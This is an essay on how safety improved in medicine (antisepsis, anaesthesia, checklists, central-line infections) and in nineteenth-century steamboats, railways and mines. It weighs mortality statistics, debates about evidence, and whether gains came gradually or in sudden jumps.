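The first published results covered the last seven months of 1847. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* points out that deaths rose in three of those months. Semmelweis blamed September's rise on careless washing and October's on doctors who examined a woman with an infected cancer and then saw other patients without washing. He learned from the October cases that living patients could also be a source of infection, but a sceptic could have concluded that the remedy was already wearing off.

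Semmelweis waited until 1861 to publish a full account, and he insulted his opponents. Stang and colleagues add that accepting his theory meant giving up the usual explanations, such as bad air, some thirty years before germ theory could replace them. Obscurity is a weaker explanation for the resistance he met, because *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* described his findings to American doctors in 1852.

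National death rates took far longer to fall. In England and Wales, according to the historian Irvine Loudon's *Death in Childbirth* (1992), between four and five mothers died per 1,000 births in the 1850s, and about four still did in the mid-1930s. Most women gave birth at home, attended by midwives and doctors whose habits varied widely. The rate then fell below one per 1,000 by 1950, with the arrival of sulphonamide drugs, penicillin, blood transfusion and better obstetric care. The decline became steeper rather than happening in a single jump, and the rate halved about every seven years, close to the pace for reported syphilis cases after penicillin.

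In the 1860s Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, drew on Louis Pasteur's research on microorganisms and began treating wounds, instruments and surgeons' hands with carbolic acid. Before this, 16 of 35 amputation patients in his wards died, compared with 6 of 40 afterwards, according to an 1895 address, *The Progress of Surgery in the Last Twenty-Five Years*. If antisepsis had made no difference, chance would have produced a result this favourable only about once in 270 times. *On Amputation* (1892) reports that deaths after major amputations at the Newcastle infirmary fell from 40 per cent in about 1872 to 8 per cent in 1878–1891. The building was old and supposedly unfit for treating wounds, so better wards can't have caused the fall.

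Some surgeons still resisted. *Carbolic Acid* (1870) reports a French journal's claim that deaths in Lister's hospital had risen since he began using the acid. *The Present Position of Antiseptic Surgery* (1891) was still responding to the surgeon Lawson Tait, who called the theory "an absolute and ludicrous logical error".

The sceptics were right about one part of Lister's method, which was spraying carbolic acid into the air during operations. The president of a Bristol medical society, in a *Presidential Address* for 1886–7, said that antisepsis had done more for surgery than anything else, but that many surgeons had given up the spray. Lister disowned it in 1890. Surgeons later began sterilising their instruments with steam and wearing rubber gloves, so even this breakthrough needed decades of correction.

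### How dangerous is an anaesthetic?

People who want to make hospitals safer often cite anaesthesia as the specialty that succeeded. Doctors have disputed its death rate almost from the start. Morgan, in *The Administration of Anesthetics* (1895), listed claims about chloroform that ranged from no deaths in over 50,000 uses to one death in 145. He complained that doctors were often unwilling to report their own fatal cases. *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether*, an early survey of 209,893 cases, relied on each hospital's opinion of what had killed the patient. Where there was no opinion, it counted the death as caused by the anaesthetic only if the patient died immediately.

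Henry Beecher and Donald Todd published the first large modern study of deaths from anaesthesia in 1954. They followed 599,548 anaesthetics at ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952, and judged that anaesthesia was the main cause of one death per 2,680 patients. Including deaths in which it was an important contributing cause made the rate 1.7 times as high, at one in 1,560. *Litigation in Anesthesia and Intensive Care Units*, a recent Italian paper, says that anaesthesia directly causes 64 deaths per 100,000 procedures. That equals one in 1,560, so it is probably Beecher and Todd's wider figure from around 1950.

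In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the US Institute of Medicine claimed that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 in the early 1980s to one per 200,000 or 300,000, which would be a 40- to 60-fold fall in less than twenty years. (*The Perioperative Surgical Home* attributes a much smaller estimate to the Institute, a fall from one in 1,000 in 1940 to one in 15,000.) Robert Lagasse challenged the 1999 claim in a 2002 paper, *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* He examined 184,472 anaesthetics given in two American hospital networks during the 1990s and found 14 deaths related to anaesthesia, or about one in 13,000.

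At one death per 200,000, Lagasse should have found about one death, but he found 14. That gap is too large to be chance, so it must come from differences in the patients or in what counted as an anaesthetic death. A rate of one in 200,000 appears in John Eichhorn's 1989 study of Harvard's hospitals, but he included only fairly healthy patients and only accidents due solely to anaesthesia. In 2012 Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues pooled 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. They also counted deaths due solely to anaesthesia, but in patients of all kinds.

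| Study | Period | Deaths counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beecher and Todd | 1948–1952 | Anaesthesia an important cause | 1 in 1,560 |
| Beecher and Todd | 1948–1952 | Anaesthesia the main cause | 1 in 2,680 |
| Bainbridge | Before 1970 | Anaesthesia the sole cause | 1 in 2,800 |
| Bainbridge | 1970s–1980s | Anaesthesia the sole cause | 1 in 19,000 |
| Eichhorn | 1976–1988 | Sole cause, healthier patients | 1 in 200,000 |
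| Lagasse | 1990s | Anaesthesia contributed | 1 in 13,000 |
| Bainbridge | 1990s–2000s | Anaesthesia the sole cause | 1 in 29,000 |

Anaesthesia became about eight times safer (Beecher and Todd's wider rate against Lagasse's) or ten times safer (Bainbridge's first period against his last) when similar definitions are compared. Comparing Beecher and Todd's first figure with Eichhorn's gives a factor of more than a hundred, but those figures use different definitions. If anything, the factors of eight and ten are underestimates, because surgeons now operate on older and sicker people. At that pace, the risk halved very roughly every 12 to 15 years, compared with every nine years for the airlines.

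The measured improvement also depends on how long investigators follow patients. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* pooled studies from 41 countries. The death rate during or soon after emergency surgery fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 since then. The death rate within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps some patients who would once have died on the operating table now die a week or two later, but the two comparisons use different sets of studies and may not be compatible.

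At a single hospital, the measured rate of deaths from anaesthesia can depend on a few judgements about cause. Sato, Ida and colleagues (2020) found in *Perianesthetic death* that 41 of 46,378 patients at a Japanese hospital died within 48 hours of an anaesthetic. They then had to sort these deaths into those due to anaesthesia, those to which it contributed, and the rest. A reviewer who blamed anaesthesia for two of the 41 would get a rate of about one in 23,000, and a reviewer who blamed it for four would get double that rate. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reported no anaesthetic deaths over eight years at another teaching hospital.

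### What made anaesthesia safer

Anaesthetists changed so many things that it is hard to credit any one change with the improvement in safety. Some of the changes were to equipment. From the 1950s, manufacturers gave each type of gas cylinder its own pattern of pins, which made it hard to connect nitrous oxide in place of oxygen. Later machines prevented the delivery of mixtures with too little oxygen.

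Other changes came from studying near misses. In 1978 the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues described interviews with 47 anaesthetists about things that had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. They used a method that psychologists had developed for military aviation, and collected 359 preventable incidents, such as a breathing tube that came loose or a syringe that held the wrong drug. Human error was the main factor in 82 per cent of the incidents, and equipment failure in 14 per cent. Cooper's work encouraged better alarms and machine design, and anaesthetists later began to rehearse emergencies on simulators, as pilots do.

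Harvard's hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national ones the next year. In Eichhorn's study, there were ten serious accidents in the 757,000 anaesthetics given before the Harvard standards and one in the 244,000 given afterwards. The accident rate fell by about two-thirds, but even if the standards had done nothing, there would have been about a one-in-five chance that no more than one of the 11 accidents would fall in the later period.

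Pulse oximetry is the best-tested of the new safeguards. The device shines light through a finger or an earlobe to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, so it can reveal low oxygen before a patient turns blue. It spread quickly through American operating theatres in the 1980s. In 1993 Jakob Moller and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 20,802 Danish surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. Staff noticed low oxygen during operations in 7.9 per cent of the patients with an oximeter and in 0.4 per cent of the others. *Pulse oximetry* reports that fewer patients in the oximeter group had signs that the heart was getting too little blood, but that complications after surgery and deaths in hospital were about equally common in both groups.

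This is weak evidence that oximeters save no lives, because anaesthetic deaths were already rare. If they occur once in 10,000 operations, we would expect about one in each half of the trial. To have a good chance of detecting a halving of this rate, researchers would need about 470,000 patients in each group. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same point about every trial of the device, and says that oximetry reduces episodes of low oxygen by a third to two-thirds. According to *Pulse Oximetry—A Perioperative Perspective*, 18 per cent of anaesthetists said it had helped them avoid a serious complication, and 80 per cent felt more confident using it.

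Most of the improvement in anaesthesia safety came before oximeters and monitoring standards were common, so they can explain only part of it. In Bainbridge's figures, the death rate from anaesthesia alone fell about sevenfold between the years before 1970 and the 1970s–1980s, and then by only another third. Cooper's study also came too late to explain much of the improvement. Better training, safer drugs and a growing number of full-time specialists seem more likely causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

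### Does every safety measure need its own proof?

In 2002 two groups of doctors disagreed in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, about whether hospitals should wait for trials before adopting sensible safety changes. Lucian Leape, Donald Berwick and David Bates argued that anaesthesia and aviation had become safer through many such changes, few of which anyone had proved to save lives, and that patients would die while hospitals waited for a trial of each. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues replied that sensible changes can fail or do harm, and that they take money and attention that hospitals could use for something better.

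Some safety measures, such as a connector that won't fit the wrong gas cylinder, are as obviously useful as a parachute, and a trial of them would be a waste of time. But doctors once thought it obvious that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. In the late 1980s, researchers tested two drugs that suppressed these heartbeats, and patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

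A simple calculation supports Leape's side on one point, which is that requiring separate proof for each change can keep hospitals from adopting changes that would save many lives together. Suppose that 1 per cent of surgical patients die, and that a hospital can make ten changes, each of which would prevent 5 per cent of the deaths. Together they would prevent about 40 per cent. A trial of any one change would need around 600,000 patients in each group to detect its effect reliably, so a hospital that insisted on separate proof would probably adopt none of them. A trial of all ten together would need only about 8,000 patients in each group. It would show whether the package as a whole reduced deaths, but not which changes were useless, so a hospital might keep a useless one for years, as happened with Lister's spray. Researchers have since tested two such packages on a large scale.

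### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team confirms, among other things, who the patient is, which operation they are about to do, and who everyone in the room is. Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues tried it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and reported the results in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009). Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced to 0.8 per cent of 3,955 afterwards, and complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. A US government website on patient safety, in its summary of the study, called this a giant leap in a field that usually measures success in incremental steps.

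A much larger test came from Ontario, where nearly all hospitals introduced a checklist between 2008 and 2010, when the province began to require public reports on its use. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so checklists may have saved some lives in Ontario, but they did not halve the death rate.

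The two groups debated the difference in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande objected that Urbach had measured the results too soon and had included many minor operations that hardly anyone dies from. Neither objection is very strong. Longer periods gave similar results in Ontario, and deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, about the same proportional fall as among all patients.

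Their better argument is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without changing how teams worked. Most of the large community hospitals claimed to use it in at least 99 per cent of operations, which Leape thought unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In Scotland, where hospitals had more help with the change, deaths after surgery fell by 39 per cent during a national safety programme, while deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no similar fall. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a coaching and team training programme had 22 per cent fewer deaths.

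David Urbach and Justin Dimick answered that hospitals which finish such a programme differ from those that don't, and that deaths in South Carolina as a whole did not fall. At a Dutch hospital, compared with patients before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower for patients whose teams completed every item and 57 per cent higher for those whose teams completed none. Skipping the checklist can't have made surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. Teams probably skipped it in desperate emergencies, which would make the checklist look good even if it did nothing. The only randomised trial that the debaters knew of, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no clear effect on deaths. Checklists probably help teams that use them seriously, but they seem unlikely to prevent anything like half of all deaths.

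### Central-line infections

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, often in intensive care, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. From 2004, Peter Pronovost led a programme in Michigan that asked staff to follow five practices, including washing their hands, covering the patient with sterile drapes and removing lines that patients no longer needed. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports that the average infection rate at 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

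The fall in the average is better evidence than the median unit's fall from 2.7 infections to zero. An average unit had only about 570 catheter-days in three months, so at a true rate of 1.2 infections per 1,000 days, half of such units would record none in a given quarter by luck, without having eliminated the problem. The size of the study also makes the fall in the average hard to dismiss.

England copied the programme in 2009 as Matching Michigan, and more than 200 intensive care units took part. Their infection rate fell to 1.48 per 1,000 days, almost exactly Michigan's. However, the units joined in stages, and infections were falling just as fast in units still waiting to start. Infections were also falling in parts of the hospital the programme did not cover. The programme's own report, *'Matching Michigan'*, concluded that the decline was probably part of a wider trend.

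For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours watching staff at work to find out why the programme added so little. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices, five stepped up what they were already doing, and 11 hardly changed. The recommended procedures had already been government policy since 2007. Many staff saw the programme as another order from above and suspected that officials would use their infection figures against them. Each unit also collected data in its own way, so the infection rates were not strictly comparable.

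These results are consistent with clean hands and sterile drapes preventing infections. A randomised trial elsewhere in the United States, cited by Dixon-Woods and colleagues, found that hospitals using the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend. English hospitals had probably begun taking the same precautions independently of the programme, so it had less to add.

Such gains can continue for years or reverse. In intensive care units in Catalonia, the infection rate fell by about 12 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, halving every five and a half years, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*. *Device and surgical procedure-related infections in Canadian acute care hospitals* found that between 2011 and 2020 the rate fell by 60 per cent in Canadian newborn units but doubled in mixed adult units. Unlike a new aircraft part,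 a sterile technique depends on someone carrying it out properly every time.

### Have hospitals as a whole become safer?

Reducing one type of infection or accident does not necessarily make hospitals much safer overall. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007, a period of great enthusiasm for patient safety. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant improvement over the six years.

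Later evidence is more encouraging. Noel Eldridge and colleagues (2022) studied 21 types of harm among about 245,000 patients in American hospitals between 2010 and 2019. The rate fell from 218 to 139 harms per 1,000 patients for those with heart attacks, and from 204 to 130 for those having major surgery. At that pace, both rates would halve in about 14 years. For patients outside the study's four main groups, the rate stayed at about 70 per 1,000, although it fell slightly after adjustment for how ill they were.

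Broader counts of harm show less progress. The inspector general of the US health department found that 27 per cent of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered harm in October 2008, and 25 per cent in October 2018. David Bates and colleagues (2023) examined 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found harm in nearly 24 per cent, and preventable harm in about 7 per cent. A famous study of New York hospitals in 1984 counted only injuries that prolonged a hospital stay or left the patient disabled, and found them in 3.7 per cent of admissions. These results suggest that American hospitals reduced the particular harms they measured and worked on, but that total harm fell much less.

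Hospitals find it harder than airlines to learn from failure. Fatal mistakes are easy to overlook when patients are already ill, and doctors may blame their own failures on difficult cases, as the study of heart surgeons suggested. Even when the cause is clear, no manufacturer can send a correction to every ward, and a lesson from one hospital may not suit another with different staff and patients.

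American hospitals admit about 34 million patients a year, and if Massachusetts is typical, more than two million of them suffer preventable harm. Airlines have so few fatal accidents that investigators can spend a year or more on each, but no agency could investigate so many hospital cases. Hospitals must therefore choose which cases to study, and they depend on reports from staff who may fear a lawsuit.

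Anaesthesia had some of the same advantages as aviation. When an anaesthetic goes wrong, the patient is often in danger within minutes, while the anaesthetist is still there, and many patients were healthy enough that people expected an explanation if they died. Anaesthetists around the world also use similar machines, so a safer connector or alarm could protect patients in thousands of hospitals, even where staff had never heard of the accident that led to it.

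## Steam boilers, railways and mines: when safety came in steps

In the nineteenth century, steamboat owners and railway companies often knew of a remedy, such as a safer connector or alarm, for years before most of them used it. Enough figures survive to check how much of the improvement in safety came suddenly, and whether laws contributed much to it.

### Exploding steamboats

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries had high-pressure boilers, which were cheap and powerful but sometimes burst. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops so that they wouldn't have to raise steam again, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

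Congress acted slowly. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about what caused explosions, and many politicians doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere with private property. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate explosions. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Congress did not pass the first safety law until 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required two inspections a year but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boiler.

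A second law, in August 1852, was much stronger. It set up a federal inspection service, licensed engineers and pilots, and required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. Inspectors also had to fill each boiler with water once a year and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler will leak or crack in this test instead of exploding. Part of the new system was less sensible. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the controversy over the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced.

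The historian John Burke told this story in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) as one of failure followed by reform. Owners' self-interest did not keep passengers safe, and public anger and scientific evidence eventually persuaded Congress to act. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, replied that steamboats had been getting safer all along. They compared explosions with person-miles, the distance travelled by everyone on board added together. This table combines their yearly figures for explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers:

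| Period | Explosions | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 100,000 tons of boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 92 | 21.1 | 15.9 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 64 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 158 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 72 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

This history partly supports both Burke and his critics. The risk per mile fell by more than half before the 1852 law, but traffic grew so fast that the number of deaths, which was what voters read about, still rose. *Steamboat Act of 1852* claims that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. That is hard to reconcile with about 390 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1851 and 1852, so the larger figure probably includes fires, collisions or accidents elsewhere.

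The explosion rate then fell by about 70 per cent, whichever denominator one uses. Langlois and colleagues' projections imply that there would have been about 130 explosions in 1853–1860 if the earlier pattern had continued, instead of 47. By AI Impacts' measure, the drop was a discontinuity equal to about 12 years of progress at the 1831–1852 rate if explosions are counted per person-mile, or 25 years if they are counted per ton. The two figures differ because boats were making more trips and carrying more people on each. The best figure is probably somewhere in between, because extra trips put more strain on a boiler but extra passengers don't.

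The 1852 law deserves much of the credit, but perhaps not all. In the years just before it, many owners had installed better water gauges and "doctor" pumps, which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was stopped. Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from the 1838 law. The explosion rate fell sharply after 1838, by somewhat more than the long-term trend would predict, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

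Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, wrote that engineers had put high-pressure engines into wide use before they understood them, and she feared that they would do the same with computers that control dangerous machines. She wrote that there had been few accidents involving computers because engineers had shown restraint in using them this way, but that such use was increasing dramatically.

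The steamboat record supports her only in part. Engineers made boilers safer by trial and error while they still disagreed about why boilers exploded, and the Franklin Institute's report reached few of them until the government reprinted long extracts in 1849. But they had an advantage that programmers lack, because a boiler that withstands one and a half times its working pressure will very probably withstand its working pressure later, while a program that has handled a million inputs correctly can still fail on the next one.

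On land, insurers did much of the inspecting. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, had reason to be strict because it paid for the damage when a boiler it had approved blew up. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state set up a board to write boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915, known as the 1914 edition. The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it, which they did one by one over decades.

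About 1,900 boiler explosions killed about 1,200 people in the United States in 1898–1903, according to a commonly quoted count. Explosions later became rare, but factories were also replacing steam engines with electric motors, so the decline can't show how much the code achieved.

### The Armagh collision

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages and tried to take the front ones ahead. The rear carriages rolled back down the hill and hit the train following behind. Counts of the dead range from 78 to 80.

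The train had a continuous brake, which acts on every carriage, but the driver had to create a vacuum to apply it. Once the crew divided the train, this brake no longer worked on the rear carriages. An automatic brake comes on by itself if the connection breaks. The official report, which the minister responsible read into Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision.

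George Westinghouse had patented his first air brake twenty years earlier. The Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, had urged companies to adopt automatic brakes in a circular of 30 August 1877. By 1889 about 60 per cent of the vehicles on English lines had brakes that met its conditions, according to figures the minister accepted in Hansard. The company at Armagh had no vehicles with such brakes. It also used block signalling, which allows only one train at a time into each section of track, on 23 of its 518 miles, according to Hansard.

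The government's first bill met ["very large and persistent opposition"](), so ministers replaced it with a narrower one.

The minister's statement in Hansard shows that the first bill also covered level crossings and wagon couplings. Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* dates the narrower law to 30 August 1889, eleven weeks after the collision and twelve years after the circular. The law let the Board order companies to adopt block signalling, automatic continuous brakes and interlocking, which links points and signals so that a signalman can't set them in conflict.

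Although the law came suddenly, railways adopted suitable brakes gradually. According to Hansard, the minister who presented the bill to the Lords said that some railways already used such brakes regularly and that the aim was to press the companies that lagged. Hansard also records that in June 1891 an MP was still asking what the Board's orders had achieved on the Armagh company's lines.

A jump in safety is also hard to find. Injuries in British train accidents had already fallen from 1,023 in 1880 to 647 in 1887, without any major new law. Deaths fell steeply from 1889 to 1890, but they would have fallen without the law too, unless there had been another disaster like Armagh. The law probably saved lives by making the companies that lagged behind catch up, but one disaster can account for most of a decade's passenger deaths, so we can't tell from the totals how many lives it saved.

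### Couplers on American railroads

American railroads offer better evidence, because coupling accidents happened every day. To join two cars with the old link-and-pin coupler, a worker stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a slot and dropped a pin through it. Experienced men were often missing fingers. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but by 1893 only about a quarter of railroad equipment had automatic couplers of any kind.

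U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, passed in March 1893, gave the railroads until January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the driver to control each train. The regulator granted extensions, and the law took full effect only in August 1900. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, gives yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling cars, which work out as follows:

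| Years | Killed per 1,000 trainmen a year | Injured per 1,000 trainmen a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894–1899 | 1.04 | 33.4 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901–1908 | 0.83 | 12.2 |

The injury rate fell by 60 per cent between 1899 and 1901, just as the law took full effect. A fall that large would have taken over 22 years on the trend of the previous five years, so it was a discontinuity of about 20 years. The large fall between 1893 and 1894 came too early for the law to explain much of it. A depression had begun, the railroads employed 11 per cent fewer trainmen, and those who kept their jobs probably coupled fewer cars.

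The benefit came so late and so quickly partly because an automatic coupler works properly only if the next car has a compatible one. If a share *q* of cars have them and cars meet at random, a share *q*² of couplings will be automatic. Equipping the first quarter of cars makes only 6 per cent of couplings automatic, while equipping the last quarter raises the share from 56 to 100 per cent. A railroad that bought automatic couplers early therefore got little for its money, and the same number of purchases did more good when railroads made them to meet a common deadline than when they were scattered.

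Deaths fell by only about a fifth between 1894–1899 and 1901–1908, much less than injuries. McDonald cites a trade journal's suggestion that better reporting of accidents hid some of the improvement. But better reporting would probably affect the count of minor injuries more than the count of deaths, so it doesn't explain why deaths fell less. Workers still had to go between cars to connect the brake hoses or free a jammed coupler, and those may have been the jobs most likely to kill them.

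Railways adopted power brakes more gradually. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* reports that 2,211 American locomotives and 7,224 cars had Westinghouse's automatic brake by 1880. A second law in 1903 required power brakes on half the cars in each train, and the regulator raised the share to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

### The Davy lamp and the use of safety to produce more

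Miners once worked by candles and open lamps, which could ignite the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy surrounded a lamp's flame with fine wire gauze, which carries away heat so fast that the flame can't spread to the gas outside. Mines in north-east England adopted the lamp within a few years. Yet a parliamentary committee in 1835 heard that explosions in Durham and Northumberland had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it.

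One explanation is that owners used the lamp to work gassy seams that they had left alone. Suppose a mine has an ordinary seam where two men die each year, and a closed seam of the same size where ten would die each year if it were worked. A new lamp prevents 60 per cent of deaths in both. If the owner keeps the gassy seam closed, deaths fall from 2 to 0.8 a year. If he opens it, they rise to 4.8, and deaths per ton rise by a fifth. The lamp works equally well in both cases, but in the second the owner has used it to mine more coal rather than to make the mine safer.

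A remedy that prevents a share *s* of the deaths per unit of use reduces total deaths only if use grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *s*). If it prevents 60 per cent of them, for example, use must stay below two and a half times its original level. This assumes that the added use is no more dangerous than the existing use, which was not true of mining in gassy seams.

The lamp also gave a poor light, which tempted miners to open it. According to Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, early safety lamps went out in a draught. A miner whose lamp went out might have to walk as far as three miles to relight it, or risk relighting it where there was gas. Better ventilation removed the gas, but the draughts it created made the old lamps harder to use. Even so, 60 per cent of British safety lamps in 1868 were of Davy's type.

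We can't tell from the number of deaths how much each explanation matters. Deaths rose by a fifth, and the region's coal output probably grew by somewhat more, so deaths per ton may have fallen slightly. We would expect a much larger fall if the lamp had worked well and owners had kept to the same seams.

Later improvements made miners much safer. Murray and Silvestre report that deaths in British coal mines fell from 41.7 per 10,000 workers in 1854 to 12.0 in 1903, a halving time of about 27 years. By 1872 the rate had fallen by more than half, so each miner's risk was declining even in decades when the number of large disasters stayed level. They credit many small improvements, such as better lamps, fans, ropes and explosives, more than laws or any single invention. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, and they could test the effect of fans only in France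 and Prussia, where more fans were associated with fewer deaths from explosions.

Mine owners and miners shared the benefits. In France, 169 miners died in accidents in 1885, and about as many died each year around 1900. But by then there were two-thirds more miners, so each miner's risk had fallen by about 40 per cent, and the mines produced nearly twice as much coal.

### When a disaster changes the rules

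The dates show that the invention, the rule and the fall in harm could be decades apart:

| Remedy | Invention | Rule | Adoption | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer steamboat boilers | Gradual, mostly by 1850 | 1852 | Began before the law | Sudden fall from 1853 |
| Automatic brakes, Britain | About 1870 | 1889 | Most English vehicles before the law | Gradual, no clear jump |
| Automatic couplers, US | 1873 | 1893, in full force from 1900 | A quarter of equipment by 1893 | Sudden fall in injuries, 1899–1901 |
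| Davy lamp | 1815 | None at first | Within a few years | No clear fall |

Steamboats and couplers show the clearest jumps. In both cases, engineers had developed remedies over many years and some owners had adopted them before a law made the rest follow. The result was a large jump in the use of these remedies, because so many owners had waited.

A disaster can end the delay in adopting a safety measure, as it did at Armagh and after a crash in 1974, when American airlines had to install ground-proximity warnings. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such disasters "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). The public and officials learn of them at the same moment, which pushes a neglected problem up the agenda and helps people who already have a solution. He found that earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers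 was ready to press for specific measures on earthquakes.

But many disasters change nothing. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that after one early steamboat explosion, city authorities sent an expert panel's recommendations to the state legislature, which ignored them. In 1868 runaway wagons at Abergele in Wales rolled downhill into an express and killed 33 people, but Parliament did not respond by making automatic brakes compulsory. The Liphook Herald's *How an 1873 rail disaster near Guildford helped launch the modern era* contrasts the Guildford crash with the one at Armagh, which led directly to a law. Historians who start from famous laws and look for the disasters behind them will miss these cases.

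They may also find a trigger where there was none. Western steamboats had about 13 explosions a year in 1846–1852, so a law passed on a random date would have had about a two-in-three chance of coming within a month after an explosion. Armagh is a more convincing trigger, because no earlier British railway accident had killed so many people and the government changed its plans within weeks. But the Board of Trade had already been recommending the same brakes for twelve years. Without that preparation, Parliament could hardly have agreed within eleven weeks on what to require.

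The United States passed its coupler law without a single great disaster to prompt it. Federal statistics published from 1889 showed that coupling cars killed about 300 workers a year and injured thousands, and the railway unions campaigned for a remedy. In Britain, the government dropped the clause on wagon couplings from its 1889 bill, although one MP reminded the Commons that a sad number of men were crushed between wagon buffers every year. Those men died one or two at a time, and Parliament did not pass a law letting the Board of Trade make rules about such dangers until 1900.

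## Nuclear technology and other cases where a failure cannot be afforded

Engineers made trains and steam boilers safer partly by studying fatal accidents. That way of learning is unacceptable when a single failure could poison a city or start a nuclear war. People who face such a danger have to rely more on anticipating failures, but much of the knowledge they need to anticipate them normally comes from earlier failures.

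### Trial and error, or trial without error

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that people should try something new only if they know it will do no harm. In *Trial Without Error*, he argued that the steam engine would never have passed that test. Someone can always imagine one more danger, so proving a technology harmless never ends, and the effort uses up money that society will need when an unforeseen danger arrives. He wanted society to depend more on resilience, by which he meant the ability to overcome difficulties after they occur. For electricity, that meant using several sources, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

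Wildavsky expanded the argument into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred resilience unless people can both predict a danger well and know what to do about it. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Competitors can learn from a firm's bankruptcy, for example. But the rule helps only if the system survives when a part fails, and Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

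Wildavsky also pointed out that society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep appearing, and concluded that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objected that many of these hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that people became healthier partly because governments looked for dangers in advance. A long run of net benefits from thousands of ordinary technologies is also weak evidence about nuclear power, whose rare failures could be enormous.

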